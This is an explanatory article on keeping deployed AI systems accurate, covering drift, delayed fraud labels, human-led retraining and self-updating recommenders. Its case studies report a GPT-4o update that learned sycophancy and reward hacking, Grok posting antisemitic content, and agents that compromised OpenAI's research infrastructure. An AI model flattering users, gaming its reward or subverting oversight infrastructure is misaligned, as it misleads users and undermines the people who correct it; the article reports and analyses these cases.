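# Self-updating AI systems and human-led retraining: the trade-offs in maintaining deployed AI

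## Why deployed AI systems go out of date, and the ways to maintain them

A deployed AI system is a program that an organisation uses on new cases, such as an email filter or a model that forecasts how many hospital beds will be needed tonight. Most such systems contain a machine-learning model, a mathematical function controlled by a large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs match a set of past examples. Conditions then change, and those examples become less representative of new cases. The organisation can keep the parameters fixed and have people replace the model from time to time, or it can let the system adjust itself while in use. Both approaches have drawbacks, and the choice between them depends largely on how soon the right answers become known.

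A bank might use a model to flag fraudulent payments. For each payment, the model computes a score from inputs such as the amount, the shop, the device and the time since the customer's last payment, and the bank blocks the payment if the score passes a threshold. The model was trained on past payments, each with a label, which is the correct answer for that case (fraud or genuine). If the model's parameters do not change between releases, it is frozen, or "locked" in regulators' terms.

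Open Banking, the body behind Britain's standard for sharing bank data, puts fraud at around one payment in 2,500 in 2025, so a program that approved every payment would be right 99.96% of the time. Researchers therefore look at precision (the share of blocked payments that were fraud) and recall (the share of fraud that the system blocked). The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the harmonic mean of the two.

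### When the labels arrive

A weather forecast gets its label, the actual outcome, the next day, but fraud labels arrive more gradually. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) described how investigators usually have time to check only a few of the riskiest alerts, while labels for nearly all other payments come several days later, after customers have had a chance to complain. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the delay on a real card system. Investigators had blocked 1% of the compromised cards an hour after the first fraud on a card and 30% after a day. Most of the rest took a week to ten days.

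Some labels take much longer to arrive. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), labels in payment systems take 120 to 180 days to mature fully. Labels for investment and romance scams can take even longer, because victims sometimes take years to realise what has happened, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which collects figures from British banks and card companies.

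Some labels never arrive. If the bank blocks a payment, there is no completed payment to dispute, so the bank does not learn whether the block was a mistake. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) rightly treats this as a separate problem from delay. Delay alone makes the measured accuracy out of date, but missing labels on rejected cases bias it, because the model's decisions determine which outcomes the bank can observe. Auditing a random sample of cases recovers some of the missing labels, though auditing costs money.

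### What can change in the world

For a model that detects payment fraud, the joint distribution p(X, y) gives the probability of each combination of inputs X and label y. It is the product of p(X), how often each kind of payment occurs, and p(y | X), how likely a payment of that kind is to be fraud. Some researchers call any change in the joint distribution concept drift. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) distinguishes three cases, which is more useful for deciding what to do.

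In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(X), changes, but the probability of each outcome given the inputs, p(y | X), stays the same. UK Finance reports that the number of regular mobile-banking users grew by more than a quarter in 2024. A fraud model trained before that growth now receives many phone payments, although its training data contained few. The fraud risk for each kind of payment may not have changed, though.

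The second case is a change in how common each outcome is, or label shift. Confirmed card-fraud cases in UK Finance's data rose from 2.69 million in 2023 to 3.78 million in 2025, while the number of cards grew by only 5%, so cases per card rose by about a third. Suppose that frauds and genuine payments each look just as they did before. A payment that the old model scores at a 10% chance of fraud then has odds a third higher, which makes the true chance about 13%. The order of the scores is still right, but the scores themselves are too low. (Strictly, p(y | X) has moved here as well. The categories overlap, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) acknowledges.)

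Concept drift in the strict sense is a change in the right answer for a given input. For example, banks introduced one-time passcodes so that only the real customer could confirm a purchase, and a correct passcode was strong evidence that a payment was genuine. Criminals now trick customers into reading the codes out, so payments with the same inputs are more often fraud. Fraudsters deliberately change their methods to get past the model, which *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls adversarial drift. The same paper notes that when labels arrive late, a change in p(y | X) can be detected before then only if p(X) also changes.

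The other two kinds of change can do damage even without concept drift. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset of card transactions. Over four successive periods, between 54% and 70% of the input features shifted significantly, and the fraud rate fell from 4.3% to 3.1% before rising to 3.75%. Two separate tests found no concept drift, and a classifier trained on labelled fraud showed no significant loss. But a frozen anomaly detector, which flags unusual payments without using labels, fell from an F1 of 0.27 to 0.20. Such a fall is weak evidence of ageing without a comparison to a freshly trained model. Here, a detector trained on the third period still reached only 0.22 in the fourth, so most of the loss came from later payments being harder to sort.

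Drift also varies in speed, which *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* measures as width, the time from the start of a change to its end. An abrupt drift has zero width. In a gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist until the new one takes over. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) adds recurrent drift, in which an old pattern comes back.

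All of these occur in payments. The average loss in a remote-purchase fraud fell from £300 to £132 over roughly a decade, slowly enough for any maintenance schedule to keep up. Christmas shopping recurs, so last December's data will be useful again. As an example of abrupt change, *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) replayed nine weeks of real transactions from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The first seven weeks each had between 38 and 90 confirmed frauds. Week eight had 235, of which 206 belonged to a single coordinated attack using small sums. Because labels were released two weeks late, the replay ended before any model could have learned from the attack.

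### How fast frozen models lose accuracy

Frozen models usually get worse with age, by amounts that vary enormously. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) ran an early broad test of four standard types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waits, flight delays and share prices. They simulated thousands of deployments, each time training a model on a year of data ending at a random date and testing it on data from a random later date. They then divided the later error by the error at training time. Models degraded with age in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs, even though the team had excluded datasets with abrupt changes.

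Knowing how the models declined is perhaps more useful to a maintainer than the 91% figure. On one weather dataset, a linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network with the same training data did well for a year and then failed suddenly. Some models also became erratic while their typical error stayed low. The 91% is a count over combinations that the researchers picked, so it does not estimate how many medical tools will degrade in service, as *High Time for Pathology AI* rightly cautions.

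In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which emergency patients would need admission. They trained it on 133,814 visits to a hospital in Western Australia in 2016 and 2017, then tested it quarter by quarter, without retraining it, on the 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The model aged only mildly by the usual measure, AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen discharged one. Its AUROC averaged 0.875 over the six years, against 0.860 in training, though it declined in the later years and fell further behind the scores of retrained models. The hospital estimates how many beds it needs by adding up the predicted probabilities, and the frozen model's estimates were off by an average of 7.4 beds a day, compared with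 4.0 to 4.5 for models retrained every quarter or half-year.

A fraud team could make the same mistake. If its model ranks payments as well as before but the predicted probabilities drift, a fixed threshold will block too many payments or too few, and AUROC will not reveal it. This makes a result from Hong Kong somewhat less reassuring. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports that models predicting deaths in 2018 scored an AUROC of 0.85 when trained on 2008 data and 0.88 when trained on 2017 data. The difference is only 0.03, but AUROC does not measure how far the predicted death rates had moved.

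Tan and colleagues compared a frozen decision-tree model for detecting payment fraud with the same model retrained periodically, each blocking 5% of transactions. Over nine weeks, the frozen model's F1 score was about four points lower. During an attack in week eight, the retrained model caught nine percentage points more of the fraud, but still missed much of it.

How much accuracy a model loses over time also depends on its design. Holzinger and Colletti trained image models to tell male from female students in American yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013, then tested them on portraits from years after the training data ended. The most accurate networks began near 93% and lost the most, almost 14 points, apparently because they relied on fine details that changed with fashion. A cruder network lost seven points. Models that sorted scientific abstracts by subject mostly lost about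 three points, but this probably understates the decay, because they all used a language encoder whose own training had already covered the later vocabulary. Sometimes a model barely decays. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) reports an average F1 of 0.87 on a risk-assessment task both with and without retraining, with a slight decline in the last two of five test periods.

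### Who changes the system, and who approves

An organisation can update a deployed AI system in several ways. In a human-led update, people decide on a change, then prepare, test and release it. An adaptive system changes its own parameters, memory, tools or rules while in use, without a person making each change. In arrangements between these two, software does the work and a person makes the final decision.

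| Arrangement | Who decides when to change | What changes | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | Nobody | Nothing | People, once, before first use |
| Updated by people on a schedule | People, who set the calendar | Usually all parameters; sometimes rules or instructions | People, for each release |
| Retrained automatically, released by people | A timer or a monitoring program | Parameters or rules of a candidate version | People, after seeing its test results |
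| Retrained and released automatically | A timer or a monitoring program | Parameters or rules of the live system | Automatic tests that people wrote in advance |
| Changed with every case | The arrival of each new case | A few parameters or memory entries, slightly | Nobody for the single change; people approved the method |

The company in *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), which forecasts the computing capacity it will need, belongs in the second row because it retrains monthly. Many organisations mix methods. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on a European Union site, describes a full retraining, which rebuilds the model from scratch, every month or year, with incremental updates in between when something is urgent. An incremental update is a small change made from one new case or a small batch. The text also describes pipelines in which a monitoring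 alert starts retraining automatically. These pipelines need a release gate, which is a set of tests that a changed system must pass before it serves users, and a way to roll back to an earlier saved version.

A single setting can separate the third row from the fourth. In the system that Tan and colleagues built, a language model (a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text) reviews past mistakes each week and suggests where new blocking rules might help. A fixed program checks the candidate rules against labelled payments and admits at most five of them. In the experiments, those rules went live without human review. In production, an optional human review can come first, and whether it is turned on determines which row the system belongs in.

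### What changes in a system built on a language model

Such systems have more parts that can change. Tan and colleagues adjusted the parameters in one variant by training a small open model on fraud outcomes. Instructions are the text that accompanies every request; theirs defined fraud and set out a five-point risk scale. Stored memory holds notes or rules from earlier cases for use in later ones. Tools are programs the model can call, for example to look up a customer's record, and a new tool can change what the system does without changing any parameters. A supplier that hosts the model can also replace it. In this study, newer releases of the commercial models did worse on the fraud test than older ones.

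A system can therefore change even when its parameters are frozen. This makes behaviour drift possible, in which the system gradually departs from the behaviour that people tested and approved. Behaviour drift can occur whether or not the world changes, unlike concept drift, in which the world changes while the model stays the same.

Tan and colleagues found an example while testing a rival method. They gave a language model with fixed parameters a free-text memory, to which it added a summary of past outcomes each week. Without the memory, the agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 blocked 6% of payments, close to the 5% that were fraudulent. With the memory, it blocked 15%. The share blocked by the agent built on Opus 4.5, also from Anthropic, rose from 5% to 32%. The memory helped catch more fraud, but precision fell sharply because the system also blocked more legitimate customers. The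 payments were identical in both conditions, so a change in the outside world cannot have caused the shift. The figures cover all nine weeks together, so they show how large the shift was but not how quickly it happened.

A bank watching a live system has no such control. If the share of blocked payments rises, the cause may be a wave of fraud or a system that has become stricter. Running a frozen copy of the approved version on the same payments helps to tell these apart. If the copy's share stays level while the live system's rises, the live system has become stricter.

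## How people update a deployed system, and how that goes wrong

Most of the work of updating a bank's fraud model comes after staff notice that it has got worse. In a human-led update, people find out what went wrong, collect examples of it, change the model or its instructions, and test the result. They then try the new version on a few customers and watch it closely so they can withdraw it if necessary. Training a model as small as a fraud detector may take only minutes or hours, so staff work and waiting take up most of the time.

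### From the first warning to the rollback

The earliest warnings come from figures that don't require fraud labels. The bank can see the same day that its model blocked 8% of payments instead of the usual 5%, or that the device name field is now empty. A fall in recall takes longer to detect because fraud labels arrive late. Collecting these figures takes little effort, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

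Suppose the alarm is real, and a shop's software triggered it by sending amounts in pence instead of pounds. A £40 order arrives as 4,000 and the model blocks it. If the bank retrained on this data, the new model would learn that amounts of 4,000 are normal for that shop, and it might then approve a £4,000 fraud once the shop corrected its software. The bank needs to repair the data feed instead. If fraud has become more common but looks the same as before, the bank can rescale the scores without changing the parameters. The bank usually does need to retrain when new fraud methods appear.

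Nobody can predict how long it will take to diagnose a problem. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments, according to the company's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model and tools to carry out a task over many steps.

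Labelling is often slower still. About one payment in 2,500 is fraudulent, so an investigator who reviewed payments at random would check 2,500, on average, to find one fraud. At two minutes each, that would take 83 hours. The bank therefore relies mostly on customers' complaints. Investigators find fraud faster if they check the riskiest payments first, but then they rarely see the frauds that the old model scored as safe.

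Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so its developers cannot rely on labels that give one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's method. Staff first train a base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning. The model generates replies to a prompt, they score each reply with several reward signals, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to this procedure separately, then combines them into one candidate update. It released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year.

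Rewriting a system's rules or instructions is much quicker than retraining it. Staff can edit a chatbot's standing instructions, or system prompt, in an evening. The edit still needs as much testing as a retrained model, because a few sentences can affect every answer.

The bank can test a candidate by replaying last quarter's labelled payments through the old and new models, then having an investigator read the payments that the two classify differently. OpenAI runs each candidate on fixed sets of questions, called offline evaluations, and experienced staff spend a long time talking to the model to judge how it behaves. OpenAI also runs safety tests that can block a launch, but in early 2025 these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used tests for problems such as deception more to track progress.

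The next step is a limited release. In an A/B test, a small group of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one, and staff compare the two. Say the bank handles a million payments a day and sends 1% of them to the new model. Of those 10,000 payments, about four are fraudulent. The bank would know by evening if the new model was blocking payments at twice the rate of the old one, but it would need weeks or months to learn whether the new model caught more fraud.

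If something goes wrong after the full release, the bank can roll back to the earlier version, provided it saved that version with its code and instructions. A great advantage of rolling back is that the bank doesn't have to diagnose the problem first. But rolling back also restores whatever fault the update was meant to fix, so it mainly gives the bank time to find a better solution.

### What people add

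A program that retrains on a timer would have trained on amounts in pence just as it would on amounts in pounds. An analyst can ask why the amounts jumped, and may find that the model doesn't need to change. Investigating changes like this is probably the most valuable thing people contribute, and the hardest to schedule.

The process also produces a fixed version. Two testers who run it on the same payments should get the same scores, though a chatbot that picks its words partly at random needs repeated runs. An auditor can load the same version a year later to find out why it blocked a particular customer. Automatic systems can save versions too, but one that changes with every payment produces too many for anyone to test them all before use.

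Someone also has to answer for the release. The manager who approved it can explain what the tests found and why the bank accepted the remaining risk. Being accountable gives the manager a reason to be careful, though it does not guarantee a good decision.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind it, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This worried OpenAI because many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The model's behaviour is called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model may exploit the quirks of the people who rate it instead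 of improving its answers.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

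A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let the total reward for a reply be (1 − w)P + wU, where P is the score from the primary signal, U is the score for user approval, and w is the weight on approval. A user asks about a poor business plan. A candid reply scores P = 0.8 and U = 0.3, and a flattering one scores P = 0.5 and U = 0.9. If w is 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.70 to 0.58. If w is 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.60. The order flips when w passes one third, even though both signals score the replies exactly as before. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI's accounts give no weights, and its training uses more than two signals.)

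OpenAI published two explanations within days of each other. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer one, OpenAI added that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It called this an early assessment. Neither explanation reports an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without one of the changes to measure how much that change contributed.

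The candidate's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and chose to launch, a decision it later described as wrong.

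The A/B results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A model that had learned to please people without helping them would probably pass. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises the score it is trained on without doing what the score was meant to measure. To catch it, a developer needs a measure that wasn't used in training, and the best one OpenAI had was the testers' impressions.

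OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, staff edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Some users had the sycophantic model for up to five days.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over faults such as deception or a bad personality, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It planned to let volunteers try updates early and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be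 minor. The commitment to act on testers' doubts is probably the most useful, since a test for sycophancy will not detect unexpected faults of other kinds.

### Grok's discarded instructions

People can also break a system without retraining it. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced this to a change made on 7 July to code that runs upstream of the chatbot. The change unexpectedly brought back instructions that xAI no longer intended to use.

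Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes some of the update's instructions, including a line telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. By xAI's account, the update also made Grok draw on users' existing posts, even extremist ones. The code was live for 16 hours before xAI suspended Grok's public replies. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

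If this account is right, better tests of the kind OpenAI lacked might not have helped xAI. OpenAI tested the model it released, but xAI's live system was running on instructions its staff had not meant to include, so they could have tested the intended prompt thoroughly and found nothing. A release test has to cover the whole assembled system, including the code that inserts the instructions.

However, there are other explanations. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a change xAI made openly over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. On 12 July, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he blamed the underlying model after spending several hours on the system prompt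 without solving the problem.

These explanations are compatible. The code change came hours before the suspension, which fits xAI's version, but the public instruction was only a few days old, and any instruction acts on what the model has already learned in training. xAI could separate the causes by giving the same posts to the same model under each set of instructions, if it had kept all of them. Musk's failed edits also show the limits of changing the instructions, which can discourage a behaviour but doesn't remove the training that made it possible.

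### When agents do the work and a person approves

People made the decisions that led to both failures. AI agents now do much of the work that comes before such decisions, at least inside the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents complete, without help, the tasks that the company's researchers give them. The rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

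OpenAI's researchers mostly build new models, but many of their tasks are also part of updating an existing one. The table matches some of these tasks to the steps above. The figures for technical questions and for environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the same findings.

| Task | Where it occurs in an update | Completed without help |
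|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Retraining | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | Finding the cause | 72% |
| Launching training runs | Retraining | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | Retraining and testing | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | Release | 25% |

Agents are fairly reliable at watching a training run but much less reliable at building the environments in which a model is trained and tested. That weakness matters because a gap in the tests let the GPT-4o update through.

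The rise since March may also overstate the improvement. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación*, 2026). Work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take substantial correction (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*). In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months involved at least one human intervention.

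People also still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's post-training researchers, who work on the stage of training that went wrong in April 2025, said people came up with every main idea they named for two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pre-training researchers, who work on the base model, said they had developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

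Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes a similar mixture in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report finds that some parts of Google's AI research and development are becoming automated while humans remain involved, but it finds no significant acceleration of the process as a whole. Across Google, AI generates 75% of new code and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. This is consistent with the report's finding, because writing code is only one part of research and an engineer can direct a change without typing any of the code.

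Reviewing so much work is difficult. By October, according to iXBT, OpenAI's agents were doing about 46 hours of work per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour days. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. In practice, people can read a sample and rely on automatic checks for the rest.

A person whose only role is to approve can still refuse. OpenAI says people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy.

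But a person needs grounds for refusing an update. If agents prepare it, write its tests and summarise the results, the approver sees only what the agents checked. OpenAI's managers had better evidence in April 2025, when human testers told them that something felt off, but they launched anyway. Without such a source, an approver adds little to an automatic release gate except someone to hold responsible if the update fails. The approver therefore needs some evidence that the agents did not produce. At the bank, an investigator could read fifty payments for which the old and new models give different results, and form a view before reading the agents' summary.

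## How a system adapts by itself

Some models learn from so many events that nobody could approve each change. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes one at Google that estimated how likely a user was to click on a given advert. It made billions of predictions a day, and Google's auctions used these and advertisers' bids to choose which adverts to show. The model learned through incremental updates, and newer adaptive systems still use the same basic procedure.

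### One small step per case

In an incremental update, the model makes a prediction and the label arrives. A program then computes the error and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

Google's model received each case as a list of inputs x, such as the words in the search query and the advert, and had a matching list w with one parameter, or weight, for each input. It added up the weights of the inputs that were present, written w·x, and converted the sum into the probability of a click, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). The label y was 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. The update rule was w ← w − η(p − y)x.

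The term (p − y)x is the gradient, the direction in which the error on this case grows fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. η is the step size, or learning rate. The general rule for other models, called gradient descent, is w ← w − η∇ℓ(w), where ℓ(w) measures the error on the case and ∇ℓ(w) is its gradient.

Suppose three inputs are present, the model predicts a 20% chance of a click, and η is 0.1. If the user clicks, each of the three weights rises by 0.08, and the prediction for the same advert becomes 24%. If the user doesn't click, each weight falls by 0.02, and the prediction becomes 19%. When the true chance is 20%, one rise of 0.08 cancels four falls of 0.02, so the weights stay the same on average. If users start clicking more often, the rises outweigh the falls and the prediction climbs, so the program doesn't need a separate test for whether conditions have changed.

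Updates like this are cheap. The program reads each case only once, and it changes only the weights of inputs that were present.

In the simplest version, the model is a single number m, a running estimate. Each new observation y changes m by η times the difference between them: m ← m + η(y − m). A bank could use this to estimate how much a customer usually spends. If m is £40, the next payment is £60 and η is 0.1, the new estimate is £42.

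### Speed and noise

A larger η lets the estimate follow real changes faster, but it also makes the estimate jump more after each unusual payment.

This trade-off can be calculated exactly if the true value moves up or down between observations by a random amount with variance q, and each observation differs from the true value by a random error with variance r. Let V be the expected squared error of m. Each update keeps a fraction 1 − η of the old error, which contributes (1 − η)²V. The noise in the new observation adds η²r, and the movement of the true value adds q. In the long run V settles where V = (1 − η)²V + η²r + q, so V = (η²r + q)/(2η − η²).

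If r = 1 and q = 0.0001, the true value typically moves by a hundredth of a typical observation error. The squared error is then about 0.010 at η = 0.01. It is about 0.05 both at η = 0.1, where nearly all of it is noise, and at η = 0.001, where nearly all of it is lag.

A frozen estimate that starts exactly right has an expected squared error of q times the number of steps, which is 0.01 after 100 steps and 1 after 10,000. An adaptive estimate with η = 0.1 that starts from the same value is less accurate than the frozen one for about the first 530 steps. By 10,000 steps, however, even a badly tuned adaptive estimate has only about a twentieth of the frozen estimate's expected squared error.

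The next table gives the long-run squared error when the pace of change differs, with r still equal to 1.

| Step size η | Slow change (q = 0.000001) | Moderate change (q = 0.0001) | Fast change (q = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.11 |

Each column has a different best row. Someone has to choose how fast the system adapts, and a good choice stops being good when the pace of change shifts. If the true value starts moving in steps ten times as large, q rises a hundredfold, and an estimate tuned for moderate change has almost five times the error it would have at η = 0.1.

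The error also depends on whether the true value keeps moving in the same direction. Suppose it moves by 0.01 every step, as in the moderate case, but always upwards. The estimate trails it by 0.01/η. At η = 0.01 the gap is 1 and the squared error is about 1, a hundred times what it was under random wandering. The best step size is now about 0.07.

In *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, Khodadadian (2026) proved error bounds that cover both kinds of movement. The step size that minimises the bound is larger when the target moves more and smaller when the observations are noisier. It should also be smaller when errors persist from one observation to the next, because averaging then removes them more slowly.

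Operators rarely know the noise level or the pace of change in advance. Khodadadian proposes running several estimates with different step sizes and combining them according to how accurate each has been. But comparing them requires additional unbiased observations of the current true value. A bank might have to pay investigators to check random payments, and somebody would still have to choose the range of step sizes to try.

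Large models often use many step sizes at once. McMahan and colleagues gave each weight its own step size, which shrank as evidence about that weight accumulated. The model therefore learned quickly about rare inputs and slowly about common ones. Compared with a single shared rate, this cut the model's ranking error (one minus its AUROC) by 11.2%, in a setting where the team considered a 1% reduction large. But step sizes that only shrink work best when the data are stable. Under one common schedule, η = 1/√t, the step size is 0.01 after 10,000 cases and 0.001 after a million. If the meaning of a common input then changes, the model will be slow to adjust.

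### Systems that update by the minute or the hour

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender system built by ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Most of the system's parameters are in embedding tables, which hold a list of numbers for each user, each item and other categories. A neural network, whose parameters are shared across users and items, combines these lists to predict what a user will do.

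In ByteDance's system, when a user clicks on something, a program pairs the click with the inputs behind the original prediction, and the training servers update the model incrementally. Separate servers answer live requests, and about every minute they receive the embeddings that have changed since the last transfer. If 100,000 embeddings change in a minute, the transfer is about 400 megabytes, whereas a whole model usually takes up several terabytes. The shared parameters change more slowly, so ByteDance transfers them once a day, when traffic is low.

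Liu and colleagues tested frequent updates by replaying a week of public advertising data. They trained a model on the first five days and let it keep learning during the last two. Models that stopped learning after day five had an AUC of about 79.43%. The model that kept learning averaged 79.66% when its new parameters went live about every five hours. Hourly updates raised this to 79.78%, and half-hourly updates to 79.80%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the interval should be as short as possible, but updating every five hours already gave about two-thirds of the total gain, and going from an hour to half an hour added only 0.02 points.

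In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous learning raised AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days, far more than in the replay. Liu and colleagues do not report how old the competing model's training data was, so some of the difference may come from comparing against a very stale model.

A later study, *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), suggests that an hour's delay in updating a model can matter. It found that more than 10% of the embedding parameters in a ByteDance system changed within ten minutes. Sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte table across a typical data-centre network takes over 26 minutes, by which time the parameters are out of date again. The study's system, LiveUpdate, avoids the transfer by using the mostly idle processors of the machines that serve users to train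 a small correction to the tables.

The team tested LiveUpdate on an eight-machine cluster with ByteDance data. Over an hour, a model without updates averaged an AUC 1.29% lower than one that received all changed parameters every ten minutes. LiveUpdate scored 0.12% higher than the regularly updated model. Yu and colleagues cite industry studies in which even smaller AUC gains, of 0.03% to 0.07%, raised revenue by 0.4% to 2.4%. But LiveUpdate's small corrections accumulated errors. Its lead began to narrow after 45 minutes, then widened again when a full set of parameters arrived from the training servers at the end of the hour.

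Clicks are convenient labels because they come quickly. Advertisers usually care more about purchases, which can follow days or weeks later. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) described in *TWICE* how the Chinese video company Kuaishou updates a purchase-prediction model every hour, even though the full outcome can take up to 30 days to arrive. They pointed out that recent labels are incomplete, and that by the time labels are complete, they are out of date.

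Suppose 2% of clicks lead to a purchase within 30 days, and 40% of those purchases happen in the first hour. After an hour, 0.8% of clicks have led to a purchase. If the model treated the rest as failures, it would learn a purchase rate less than half the true one. TWICE has the model predict the 30-day rate, multiplies it by the share of purchases expected within an hour, and compares the result with what happened in that hour. A second, smaller model learns the expected share from purchases as they come in. It has to account for past traffic, since a big campaign last week produces many purchases from week-old clicks today, even if buyers are no slower than before.

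On Kuaishou's data, a model that treated one-hour outcomes as final had an AUC of 0.908. TWICE reached 0.919, and a model given the final outcomes early, which is impossible in practice, reached 0.923. In an eight-day live trial, TWICE raised revenue by 1.9% and conversions, the actions that advertisers want, by 2.1%, and Kuaishou then adopted it for all traffic. The production model it beat also received regular updates, so the trial measured the benefit of better handling of late labels, not the benefit of automatic updating over a frozen model.

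A new recommender at Yandex Music learns from recent interactions while in use. In *Gryphon-v2*, Lipkina, Tikhonovich and colleagues (2026) found that it increased the number of active users by 1.41% in a live trial. But the new model also replaced a chain of more than 15 components, and the trial did not isolate the effect of updating it online.

Other companies update less often. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender that receives new training data each day, built from that day's interactions. Chatbots generally change even less often. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a chatbot during a conversation does not alter its parameters, because developers adjust those in large batches before release. One exception is the coding tool Cursor, which has trained on user feedback in cycles of about five hours.

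### The case for automatic adaptation

Recommenders offer favourable conditions for learning in use, since users respond quickly and one poor recommendation does little harm. The general argument for letting a system update itself depends on six premises:

1. The world changes faster than people can retrain the system.
2. The system gets timely and correct signals of its errors.
3. Learning new patterns does not destroy old ones.
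4. The system's own actions do not produce the signals.
5. The signals stand for what the operators want, and nobody can game them.
6. Operators or automatic checks catch bad updates before they do much harm.

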